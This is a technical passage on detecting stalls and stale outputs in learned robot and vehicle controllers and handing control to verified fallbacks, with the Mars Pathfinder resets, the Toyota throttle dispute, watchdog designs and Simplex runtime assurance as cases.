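An engineer who can't make the model faster can at least check whether its last chunk of actions still suits the scene. Pan and colleagues first measured how well a robot performs without this check. On a set of simulated arm tasks, a VLA completed 64.5% when the robot executed 10 actions from each chunk and 48.7% when it executed 50. Executing 50 required a quarter as many calls to the model.

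The monitor, VLA-Corrector, is a small network that predicts how the camera picture should change after each action and scores the mismatch with the actual change. When the score stays unusually high, relative to the last 15 scores, for five steps in a row, the software discards the remaining actions in the chunk and calls the large model again, steering the new chunk back towards the expected motion. Requiring five steps prevents a single odd picture from triggering a new call.

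With the monitor, success at 50 actions rose from 48.7% to 64.4% in the main comparison and to 58.7% in a separate comparison of chunk lengths. Discarding old actions accounted for most of the gain in the main comparison, since it reached 60.4% without the steering. On a real arm, the benefit was largest when people moved objects during the task:

| Real-arm tasks (60 trials each) | Without monitor | With monitor |
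|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 70.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise alignment | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Objects moved during the task | 40.0% | 68.3% |

The monitor needs 27 ms for each check but runs in parallel, so it delays the control loop by less than 0.01 ms. However, the arm gets a new action only after 370 ms, plus the time between the two pictures that the monitor compares. At 50 commands per second, five steps account for 100 ms of the 370 ms, the check for 27 ms and the steered call for 243 ms. In 370 ms, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could cover more than 18 cm. The monitor helps an arm recover from a bad grasp, but it is too slow to protect a hand a few centimetres away.

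Discarding the chunk also leaves the robot with no actions while the new call runs, which takes 13 steps at this rate. If the robot can't safely hold still, it needs another source of commands during that time.

### Running out of actions

The same gap appears whenever a call takes longer than the remaining actions last. In the robot tests of real-time chunking, 25 actions remained when each call started, enough for about half a second. The software estimates the delay from only the last ten calls, so it underestimates the first slow call in a burst. If the call takes a little longer than estimated, the robot executes actions beyond the frozen ones, and the new chunk may not join smoothly. If it takes longer than about half a second, no actions remain. The pseudocode that Black and colleagues published reads the next action from the chunk but has no rule for reaching the end, so anyone who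 builds on it has to add one.

Huang and colleagues' van had such a rule. Each plan covered 4 s. When a plan ran out, the controller held its last command, and if no new plan arrived within another 1.5 s, it stopped the van. On the two trips where the van left its lane while the small network LTF was driving with an extra 2 s of delay, it spent 44% of the time on expired plans, and the steering wheel swung increasingly far, up to 220 degrees. The rule didn't stop the van because new plans kept arriving before the 1.5 s ran out.

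Longer chunks make the machine less likely to run out of actions but let it act on older information. A chunk has to outlast the slowest model call the engineer expects, and the response times in the first table, plus camera and motor delays, have to fit within the reaction budget. If no chunk length meets both conditions, the model is too slow for the task, and the machine has to move more slowly or use a faster model for urgent responses.

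### Smooth motion from a stalled model

A robot that waits for its model visibly stops when the model stalls, but one that uses asynchronous chunks keeps moving normally until its queued actions run out. If the model crashes just after delivering a 50-action chunk with a 12-step delay, the arm still has 38 actions left, or 0.76 s of normal-looking motion. The van could drive for up to 5.5 s after the last picture its planner had used, which is 22 m at its top speed of 4 m/s.

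Software that watches only the motor commands won't detect this either, because the commands keep changing, unlike a frozen output, and each arrives on time. Smoother joins between chunks make the problem harder to detect. Every command therefore needs to carry the time of the observation it was based on, so that a monitor can check how old the information is as well as whether a command arrived.

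## Detecting a stall

A robot arm that is still working through its queued actions looks normal even if its model has crashed, so the machine needs a separate device or program to detect missing outputs. The basic device is a hardware watchdog timer, a counter that runs independently of the software and that the software must reset regularly. If the software freezes, the counter reaches its limit, and the watchdog restarts the processor or triggers some other response. According to the documentation for the CentOS operating system, an external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive.

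### Stronger watchdogs

A simple watchdog confirms only that some piece of code is still resetting it. If a faulty program is stuck in a loop that happens to contain the reset instruction, the watchdog never trips. Engineers therefore use stricter checks as well:

| Check | What has to happen | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timer | A reset before the time runs out | The processor freezes |
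| Windowed timer | A reset that is neither too late nor too early | The control loop skips the network and runs far too fast |
| Question and answer | The right reply to a changing question, on time | A faulty program keeps sending the same reset signal |
| Alive supervision | The right number of progress reports in each period | The planner runs three times a second instead of ten |
| Deadline supervision | The right amount of time between two points in the code | One inference takes 0.6 s instead of 0.2 s |
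| Logical supervision | Steps in a permitted order | The program sends a command without running the network first |

In a question-and-answer watchdog, a second chip sends a different number each time, and the processor has to compute the matching reply. Designers can build the reply from the results of small self-tests, so a processor that makes arithmetic errors also fails the check.

The last three checks come from AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars. Each task reports when it reaches certain checkpoints in its code, and a program called the watchdog manager compares these reports with limits set by the engineers. The manager resets the hardware timer only while the reports stay within those limits. Early versions had alive supervision. According to the change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), the September 2010 release added deadline and logical supervision,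 along with windowed watchdogs.

Deadline supervision can miss a complete stall. If the manager calculates the time between two checkpoints only when a task reaches the second, a task that hangs between them never triggers the check. Alive supervision or a separate timer has to cover that case.

### Frozen data

A program can pass all of these checks while it works on frozen data, such as the last picture from a camera process that has hung.

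A sequence counter reveals the simplest cases. The sender increases a number by one in every message, so the receiver can detect a repeated message from a repeated number and a lost message from a gap. These counters are often short. For example, a counter with 16 values returns to the same number after 16 messages, so it can't reveal the loss of exactly 16 in a row. The receiver therefore needs a timer too.

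A timestamp also shows how old the data is, if it records when the camera took the picture and every later component passes it on unchanged. If a component copies an old picture into a new message with the current time and the next number, the message passes both checks. The clocks also have to agree, because a camera clock that is 50 ms ahead makes every picture seem 50 ms newer than it is. If the camera itself keeps sending the same image with new timestamps, software can detect this by comparing pixels, because sensor noise normally makes two pictures differ slightly even when the scene is still.

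Values of different ages can also mislead crash investigators. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, reported in the Federal Register (2016) on the data recorder of a 2010 Lexus that had hit a building. The recorder showed the brake on and the accelerator fully pressed at the moment of impact, but the brake reading updated immediately and the accelerator reading could be 0.512 s old. A separate control unit had no record of anyone pressing both pedals at once on that drive. NHTSA concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake and touched the brake only after releasing it.

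### Silent or slow

A monitor that receives no output can't distinguish a stopped process from a slow one without some assumption about timing, because a slow process could still respond after a silence of any length.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied processes that have to agree on a value. They proved that if messages and computations can take any length of time, and even one process may crash, no deterministic method can guarantee that the others reach agreement. Roughly speaking, the others can't always wait for a silent process, because it may have crashed, but they can't always decide without it either, because it may just be slow and about to send a message that changes the result.

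Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how good a failure detector must be for processes to reach agreement. They described detectors by their completeness (whether they suspect crashed processes) and their accuracy (whether they avoid suspecting working ones). A detector can make infinitely many mistakes and still be good enough, provided that most processes keep working and that, after some point, it never suspects one particular working process. If delays have an unknown limit, an engineer can build a suitable detector by lengthening the timeout after each false alarm.

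This guarantee is not enough for a car. It is a liveness property, so it sets no limit on how long the detector takes to notice a crash, and a timeout that keeps growing will eventually exceed the reaction budget.

If a network has a proven worst-case execution time of 0.25 s and has produced no output by 0.26 s, something is wrong. Engineers rarely have such a bound for a large network on a closed GPU, so in practice every timeout relies on an unproven assumption that a process which has produced nothing for that long will not answer soon enough to be useful.

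The engineer can count any controller that misses its deadline as failed, whether or not the process has crashed, because a late command is useless in either case. This rule is simple, but the system will sometimes replace a controller that was about to recover. The system also has to block commands from a controller it has replaced. Otherwise, the slow controller may resume and command the brakes at the same time as its replacement.

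### Choosing the timeout

Suppose a car's controller sends ten heartbeats a second and 1% of them are late. A watchdog that trips at the first late heartbeat would trip about 360 times an hour, so the engineer makes it wait for several in a row. If each heartbeat is late independently of the others, the number of false trips per hour is about

3,600 · f · pⁿ

where f is the number of heartbeats per second, p is the fraction that are late, and n is the number in a row that causes a trip. With f = 10, p = 0.01 and n = 3, this gives 0.036 false trips an hour for one vehicle, or one every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have 36 an hour.

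Waiting for three late heartbeats means 0.3 s of silence since the last one, and a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in that time. Here are the results for other choices of n:

| Late heartbeats before a trip | Silence | Distance at 20 m/s | False trips per hour, one vehicle | False trips per hour, 1,000 vehicles | One vehicle, if lateness comes in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 4 m | 3.6 | 3,600 | 90 |
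| 3 | 0.3 s | 6 m | 0.036 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 8 m | 0.00036 | 0.36 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 10 m | 0.0000036 | 0.0036 | 11 |

If the network stalls once in 1,000 hours of driving, a watchdog that waits for three heartbeats produces 36 false trips for every real one. With four, it produces about one false trip for every three real ones. That seems well worth another 0.1 s, but the time may not be available. The car's 0.83 s reaction budget, which covers every step from sensor to brakes, allows 0.30 s for detecting a stalled network and leaves 0.10 s in reserve. Waiting for a fourth heartbeat would use the whole reserve.

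In the last column of the table, late heartbeats are no longer independent. Overall, 1% of heartbeats are still late, but after each late one, the next has a 50% chance of being late too. The watchdog that waits for three late heartbeats in a row then trips 45 times an hour instead of once every 28 hours. To get back to the original rate, it would have to wait for 14 in a row, and the car would travel 28 m in those 1.4 s.

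A longer timeout is therefore a poor remedy for bursts. It's better to find and remove their cause, such as heat or a background program. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help much either, because a program that blocks the processor for 0.3 s delays all the heartbeats due in that time. An engineer can check how serious the problem is by recording heartbeats over many hours of normal operation and counting how often three late ones come in a row.

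The best timeout also depends on what the car does after a trip. Many false trips are acceptable if it only eases off the accelerator for a moment, but if it brakes hard on a motorway, each false trip is itself a hazard.

### Mars Pathfinder, 1997

The spacecraft Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it started gathering weather data, it began to suffer total system resets, as Jones (1997) recounts in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars*.

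As Reeves describes in *Priority Inversion*, a single computer controlled the spacecraft and exchanged data with its instruments over a shared data bus. The computer ran many tasks, and a task with a higher priority could interrupt one with a lower priority. The resets happened like this:

1. The weather task, which had a low priority, locked a resource that tasks used to pass data to each other.
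2. A high-priority task that distributed data from the bus needed the same resource and had to wait.
3. Tasks of medium priority interrupted the weather task, so it couldn't finish and release the resource.
4. At the start of the next bus cycle, another task checked whether the distribution task had finished. It had not, so the software reset the computer.

Computer scientists call this priority inversion, because the medium-priority tasks in effect delayed a higher-priority one. None of the tasks had crashed, and each was doing what its programmers had intended.

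*The case of Mysterious System Resets on Mars Pathfinder* describes the check in the fourth step as a watchdog timer and reports at least four resets. In AUTOSAR's terms, the check was closer to deadline supervision, since it tested whether a particular task had finished on time. It detected that the task was late but couldn't identify why. Resetting the computer cleared the blockage but didn't fix its cause, so the fault came back.

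Jones writes that each reset lost data, but Reeves replies that data already collected survived and that the craft had to postpone the rest of the day's activities. The spacecraft could tolerate this delay because it was standing on the ground, but a car moving at 50 km/h usually can't wait for its computer to restart.

The engineers fixed the fault by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a low-priority task the priority of the most important task waiting for it. The weather task could then finish without interruption from the medium-priority tasks. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky. Reeves's team had seen the resets before landing but hadn't been able to reproduce them, a common problem with faults that depend on the exact timing of several tasks.

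### The Toyota throttle dispute

Engineers agreed on what had happened in the Pathfinder case, but they still disagree about a fatal 2007 crash of a Toyota Camry in Oklahoma. A jury decided in 2013 that Toyota's engine control software was to blame for the car's unintended acceleration, according to a 2016 review of the case in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, explained to the court in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (Barr, 2013) that the car's main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, which the court called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and set the throttle angle. The operating system kept one bit in memory for each task, and if a fault cleared that bit, the task never ran again. If this happened to Task X, another task would keep driving the throttle motor according to the last angle Task X had set. In the terms used for the car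 and the crate, this is a frozen output. Barr told the court that such a "task death" more likely than not caused the crash.

Barr thought the watchdog should have caught the stall, but experts who had studied the same source code described the watchdog differently. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the lowest-priority task reset the timer. That task runs only when the others leave it time, so a missing reset reveals an overloaded processor. According to Barr, the timer was reset by a regular timer interrupt, which can keep running even when the processor is overloaded. He found that overloads of up to 1.5 s could pass undetected.

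Neither arrangement would normally detect that one task among many had stopped running. In NASA's version, a stopped task even leaves more processor time for the task that resets the watchdog.

Barr's slides list what happened when engineers stopped each task in tests on cars, supplemented by analysis of the code:

| Result of the task's death | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the processor | 1 |
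| The engine stalled for another reason | 4 |
| A safety check acted, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
| Not detected in at least one test | 15 |

Eight of the 15 undetected tasks controlled the spark plugs, and losing one of those seems more likely to make an engine misfire than speed up. Task X is among the four that depended on the driver. In one test with the cruise control set to 109 km/h, the car accelerated past 145 km/h after Task X stopped, and no safety check acted for 30 s. Most of the software's own fail-safe modes couldn't help because they were part of Task X, including, according to Barr, all five that NASA had described.

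These tests are good evidence that the car's protection against a dead task was weak. The engineers stopped the tasks deliberately, so the tests don't show that a task had ever died in a customer's car.

NASA had looked for a software cause in 2010, three years before the trial. It listed an undetected malfunction of the main processor as one of two hypothetical ways the electronics could cause unintended acceleration. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would start such a malfunction. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

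In its software appendix, NASA reports that an automated search of the program's possible behaviours found some potential problems. NASA set them aside because they all required "unrealistic timing delays" and none could be tied to unintended acceleration. The first reason depends on NASA's knowledge of how the tasks behaved, which Barr argues was incomplete. Barr says that Toyota had told NASA the program used 41% of a critical area of memory, when the true figure was 94%, and that NASA wrongly believed the main processor's memory had hardware protection against flipped bits.

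The testimony did not persuade NHTSA. It wrote in the Federal Register notice about the Lexus that nobody, including the consultants who had testified, had identified "a specific and reproducible mechanism" for unintended acceleration. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) attributes most reports of low-speed surges to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. That finding covers incidents such as parking accidents, so it doesn't establish what happened in the Oklahoma crash.

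Cummings, who reviewed the trial for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, also rejects Barr's explanation of the crash. A second processor in the car ran a "brake echo check". If Task X had died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the check would have closed the throttle to idle about 0.2 s later and stalled the engine about 3 s after that. Cummings relied on the trial documents and had not seen the source code. Cummings's company has since worked for several carmakers, as disclosed in the article.

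Barr answers that the check fails in one situation, when the driver is already touching the brake as Task X dies. Nothing then changes until the driver takes their foot completely off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car. The tests confirmed this behaviour. So the theory holds only if the task died while the driver's foot was on the brake and the driver never fully released the pedal, even while pumping it. That is possible, but no recording shows that it happened.

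Both investigations found that the software kept no record that could have resolved the question. NASA noted that there was no way to capture the software's state before an incident, and Barr observed that restarting the car erased the evidence. The case that the watchdog could miss a dead task is much stronger than the case that a dead task caused this crash. The risk of missing a dead task is enough reason for watchdog designers to supervise every task the throttle depends on and to save the results where a restart can't delete them.

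### What to monitor in a learned controller

Many programs send their heartbeat from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work. This has the same weakness as resetting a watchdog from a timer interrupt, because the thread can keep running while the network hangs. The program should send the heartbeat at the end of the chain, after the controller has produced a new command from a new picture.

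Even then, the picture may have waited in a queue or come from a frozen camera. The most useful single quantity to monitor is the age of the observation behind the command that the machine is currently carrying out:

age = current time − time at which the sensor took the observation

Suppose a car's commands are normally based on pictures 0.3 to 0.4 s old, and the monitor trips when that age reaches 0.5 s. If the camera, a queue or the network freezes, the brakes receive no commands based on newer pictures, and the age of the last picture keeps rising. The monitor trips 0.5 s after that picture was taken, whichever component failed. If a command uses several pictures or sensors, the monitor should track the oldest input that matters for the decision.

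The monitor has to calculate the latest command's age on its own schedule. If it does so only when a command arrives, it can't detect that commands have stopped entirely, which is also a limitation of deadline supervision. The monitor should run close to the motors or brakes, on hardware that doesn't depend on the AI's computer, so that it also detects delays and losses over the vehicle's wiring or Wi-Fi.

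A robot that executes chunks of actions needs a higher limit because it acts on old observations even when working normally. On the van that Huang and colleagues tested, the current plan was typically based on an image 2.26 s old. A limit of 0.5 s would have tripped constantly, and a limit above 2.26 s would have permitted more delay than many emergencies allow. If no limit is both long enough for normal operation and short enough for emergencies, the controller is too slow for the task, whatever monitor is used.

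A controller can also keep producing new commands from new images without making progress on its task. A robot arm may keep pulling at a locked drawer, or a planner may keep switching which side of an obstacle to pass. Watchdogs that check only timing will not detect this. CentOS's documentation classifies a lack of progress as a logical fault, separate from a missed deadline.

To detect a stall, the engineer has to choose a measure of progress and a time limit. For an arm reaching for a cup, the rule could be that the gripper gets at least 1 cm closer every 5 s until it touches the cup. This is a bounded response requirement, so software can check it while the robot runs. The measurements should come from the arm's joint sensors or another source outside the model, because a model that is wrong about the cup may also be wrong about the arm's progress towards it.

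Progress checks produce more false alarms than age checks because machines often have good reasons to wait. A car at a red light makes no progress for a minute, and a robot arm may need to hold still while somebody reaches past it. The engineer can list the acceptable reasons for waiting and set a time limit for each. But if the network wrongly detects a red light, that would also count as an acceptable reason, so a long wait needs confirmation from another source, such as a map that shows whether the junction has traffic lights.

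## Handing over to a fallback controller

When a monitor detects a stall, a fallback controller has to take over the motors or brakes. It is usually much simpler than the network. It may only be able to brake in a straight line or hold an arm still, but engineers can establish in advance what it will do and how long that takes.

### An untrusted controller, a trusted one and a switch

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module, also verified, selects which controller's commands reach the machine.

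*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains handing over to a fallback with a sorting example. Programmers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they can. The system starts a timer, runs the fast program and checks whether the resulting list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting instead. The answer is always correct, and the longest possible wait is known.

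Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is right. The decision module in Sha's design therefore checks where each command would lead, and blocks any that could take the machine beyond the states the simple controller can handle. The Boeing 777 similarly uses control laws from the older 747 to back up its main flight-control software, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which those laws can keep it stable.

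Aircraft engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM describes it in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time needed to initialise the fallback. The fallback's output must be available at the moment of selection, which rules out a program that takes two seconds to start. The switch must pass on exactly one controller's commands at any time.

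ASTM allows the untrusted controller to operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it:

coverage = (D_F1 ∪ D_F2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_F is the set of conditions one fallback can handle, and each D_M is the set one monitor covers. If a car's only fallback brakes without steering, sharp bends are outside the coverage, however good the watchdog is.

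### How early the switch must happen

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of permitted states that the machine never leaves once the fallback is in control. For a car heading for a stationary obstacle, with a fallback that only brakes, it consists of all states in which

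D ≥ v²/2b

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate. At 20 m/s and 6 m/s², the limit is 33.3 m.

A car that switches at 33.3 m will crash, because the fallback doesn't take effect immediately. If detection, switching and building up brake pressure take δ seconds in total, the switch has to begin while

every state reachable within δ is in the recoverable set.

Suppose δ is 0.6 s. If the car holds its speed during that time, it covers 12 m before the brakes grip, so the boundary is 12 + 33.3 = 45.3 m from the obstacle. But a failing controller may have left the throttle open. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 12.36 m and reaches 21.2 m/s. It then needs 37.45 m to stop, which moves the boundary to 49.8 m. An engineer who can't rule out the open throttle has to use the larger figure.

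The decision module may also check the car's state only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 s, the car can cross the boundary just after one check and continue for 0.1 s before the next. This moves the two boundaries out to 47.3 and 52.7 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that instead computes the reachable states while the car is driving, and switches to the fallback controller if any of them would touch an obstacle.

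A switch based on distance works even if no watchdog has noticed the stall, because crossing the boundary triggers it whatever the reason. The switch needs its own up-to-date measurements of distance and speed. It also can't help if an obstacle first appears inside the boundary. If a crate lands 40 m ahead, and that is already inside the boundary, this fallback can't prevent a collision. It could have done so only if the car had been travelling more slowly beforehand.

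The choice of fallback also changes the boundary. Moving 3.5 m sideways into a free lane at 6 m/s² takes 1.08 s. With the same 0.6 s delay, a car at 20 m/s needs 33.6 m to swerve around a stationary obstacle, compared with 45.3 m to stop. A fallback that can steer has a larger recoverable set, but it is harder to verify and requires confirmation that the lane is free.

### What to send in the meantime

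The motors and brakes need some command between the network's last usable output and the fallback's first. There are three obvious choices, and for a car they work out like this:

| Command during the gap | Car braking hard | Car accelerating gently | Car in a long bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Keeps braking | Keeps accelerating | Keeps turning, even after the bend ends |
| Go to zero | Releases the brakes | Coasts | Goes straight on |
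| Follow a stored safe plan | Brakes as planned | Slows down as planned | Follows the bend |

Setting the command to zero can be the worst of the three, even though it sounds cautious. If a car at 20 m/s has just begun to brake and releases the brakes for 0.6 s, it needs another 12 m to stop. In a bend with a radius of 200 m, straightening the wheels for 0.6 s puts the car 0.36 m off its path. A robot arm stops when its commanded velocity is zero, but it can drop whatever it is holding if its commanded torque is zero.

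Holding the last command is acceptable if the gap in output is short and the safety margin allows for the worst command that could be held. A stored plan is better for longer gaps because it can take a vehicle through the rest of a bend and then stop it gradually. However, a simple controller has to keep running to follow the plan, and someone must have made sure beforehand that the plan is safe.

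### Plans that always have a safe ending

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to justify trusting a fallback. Engineers can verify it thoroughly in advance, as with the automatic system that rolls and pulls up an aircraft about to hit the ground. Alternatively, the computer can check a specific safe trajectory during operation and keep the latest one ready, so the program that produced it needn't be trustworthy.

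Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied the second approach to city driving. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the method in detail. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

1. It predicts every place that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds if they obey the traffic rules.
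2. It takes the planner's new plan and finds the last moment at which the car could abandon it and still avoid all those places.
3. It cuts the plan off there and adds a fail-safe continuation, such as braking to a standstill or swerving into the next lane.
4. It checks the result. If the new trajectory passes, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the car carries on with the old one, including its fail-safe ending.

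The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it is following a verified trajectory in one cycle, in the next it either receives another verified trajectory or continues with the one it has, so it remains safe.

This handles stalls well. If a plan is rejected or late, or the planner crashes, the car reaches the end of the approved part and continues into the fail-safe part. Nobody has to choose a timeout for the planner, and a brief delay has no effect if a new trajectory arrives before the old one starts to brake. This also works if the checking software stalls, provided the stored trajectory is not lost.

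Pek and Althoff require a fail-safe trajectory to end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, so that it doesn't lead to a crash a second after it ends. When the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car, one way to meet this requirement is to keep the minimum gap from the RSS formula, assuming the car doesn't accelerate before it brakes. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.6 s, and the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 20.3 m.

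The computation is fast enough to repeat in every cycle. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) reports two simulated examples in which prediction, planning and checking together took 16 ms on a highway and 14 ms in a city. These are individual timings, not worst-case bounds, but an occasional slow cycle only makes the car fall back on its stored trajectory.

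In the 2020 study, the car executed only safe trajectories in critical scenes recorded from real traffic, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Pek and Althoff also tested their method on a real BMW, including with random steering and acceleration commands. Both are good tests of whether the safety layer can cope with a bad planner. But the recorded road users couldn't react to the car, so the first test can't show what would have happened if it had braked in front of somebody who wasn't expecting it.

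### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2020 study proves what it calls legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. If somebody breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that person will obey it and plans again. It can't do this during a stall, so the car follows a trajectory that the software checked before the violation. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 s, so a stall and a driver running a red light in the same few seconds can cause a crash that neither would cause alone.

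The predictions also depend on numerical limits. In the city example, Pek and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s². A pedestrian who starts running and accelerates at 2 m/s² is 0.7 m outside the predicted area after one second and 2.8 m outside it after two. Higher limits would account for more pedestrians' movements but also block more of the road, so the car would brake more often.

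A crate falling off a lorry isn't a legal manoeuvre by a road user. The 20.3 m gap is enough if the lorry brakes, because the lorry needs 25 m to stop. But if a crate lands right behind the lorry and stays there, the car covers 12 m before its brakes grip, has 8.3 m left, and hits the crate at about 17 m/s. The method also assumes that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view, and that drivers behind the car keep their distance. A driver who follows too closely may be legally responsible for a crash, but the people in both cars can still be hurt.

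Finally, the fallback depends on the brakes and tyres performing as expected. Suppose the switch happens at 45.3 m but the road is wet, so the car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 6. It hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h), even though all the software ran correctly and on time. Engineers can assume a cautious value for braking or measure the grip as the car drives. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to some physical failures. It adds a monitor that can trigger the switch when the machine stops behaving as its model predicts, and a fallback designed to tolerate such changes.

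### A learned scheduler with a certified schedule behind it

The same principle can protect the computer's own timing. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) studied a computer with six chips for running neural networks. Some jobs recurred at fixed intervals and had hard deadlines, while others arrived unpredictably and had soft ones. A learned scheduler decided which job to run on which chip.

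Before operation, the system computes a reference schedule in which every hard job meets its deadline even if each step takes its worst-case time. Every 5 ms, the learned scheduler proposes what to run next. A fixed program accepts the proposal only if the computer could return to the reference schedule afterwards. To pass, the proposal must complete everything the reference schedule would have completed by then and must not delay the start of any later step. If the proposal fails, the computer runs the reference schedule for that stretch and discards the proposed soft jobs.

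Adding up the remaining work would not be a sufficient check. Blanco and colleagues give the example of two processors with 10 units of time each and three jobs of 6 units each. The total is 18 units, less than the 20 available, but one processor would have to run two jobs, which take 12 units.

They then removed the check to find out how much it contributed. These are the results under heavy load, with a soft job arriving every 10 ms on average:

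| | Hard deadlines met | Soft deadlines met |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler with check and fallback | 100% | 81.4% |
| Learned scheduler alone | 99.8% | 81.4% |

The fallback had almost no downside because the learned scheduler rarely needed it. But the 0.2% of hard deadlines that the scheduler missed without the check still matter, because at that rate a controller with ten hard deadlines a second would miss one every 50 s on average. Most of the other schedulers missed many more hard deadlines without the check, and none with it.

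The experiments were simulations, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the worst-case times behind the reference schedule. Blanco and colleagues used measured execution times for each layer of the networks. On a closed GPU, where nobody can bound those times with certainty, a step that overran its limit would invalidate the reference schedule as well as the proposal.

### How the backup fails with the main controller

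*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is guaranteed to be safe only if its safety controller and decision module execute correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, an operating-system crash stops them all. They may also share less obvious parts, such as the power supply, the clock, the camera and the cable to the brakes. Even without a crash, a language model that occupies the processor can delay the small controller meant to replace it, as in the robot that Song and colleagues simulated.

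A small shared risk can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the network stalls once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails to respond one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both happen at once every 10 million hours on average. But if just 1% of the network's stalls come from a fault that also disables the fallback, both fail about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Reducing the fallback's other failures would hardly improve this figure.

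Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always gets to run on time. One way to meet both conditions is to build the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it. The framework of Pek, Koschi and Althoff keeps the last fail-safe trajectory in a redundant memory, which they say makes a second computer for the safety layer unnecessary. That seems too optimistic for a car whose computer has failed completely, because a working processor still has to read the trajectory, measure the car's position and command the steering and brakes.

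An engineer can test for shared faults by cutting the power to the main computer, overloading its processor and freezing its camera feed, checking each time that the fallback acts within its 0.6 s limit.

### Returning control to the network

Many stalls end by themselves, and the network usually controls the machine better than the fallback does. But returning control to the network too readily can cause flapping, in which the system keeps switching between the two. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it.

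Each handover uses up distance. The 45.3 m boundary allows for one gap of 0.6 s. If the network regains control just inside the boundary and stalls again, the car travels another 12 m without braking, and it no longer has that distance to spare. Rapid switching can also destabilize a machine that either controller would keep stable alone, because each may undo the other's corrections.

So the condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for staying with the network. A reasonable rule for the car would require all of the following:

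- The car is far enough inside the recoverable set to survive another full stall, with some distance to spare. If it switches to the fallback at 49.8 m, it might switch back only above 60 m.
- The network has produced punctual commands from new pictures for several seconds while the fallback was driving.
- The network's first command is close to the fallback's current one, or the system blends the two, so that the steering doesn't jerk. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts of this kind.
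- The system has deleted any commands left over from before the stall.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) derives such a rule for a machine following a path. The aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM also accepts that returning control may be impossible or undesirable. If the network has stalled three times in ten minutes, for example, the fallback should probably end the trip. A network that frequently stalls needs repair, and ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design.

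### The driver as a fallback

The standard lets a human act as the recovery function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues note in *ASTM F3269* that test flights of autonomous aircraft commonly rely on a safety pilot to deal with anything that goes wrong. In cars with partial automation, the driver often has this role. People can handle situations that no simple controller can, but they take seconds to respond, and their response times vary greatly.

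UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, allows time for the driver to take over. The system issues a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 s after the demand. In 10 s, a car travels 200 m at 20 m/s and 361 m at 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows.

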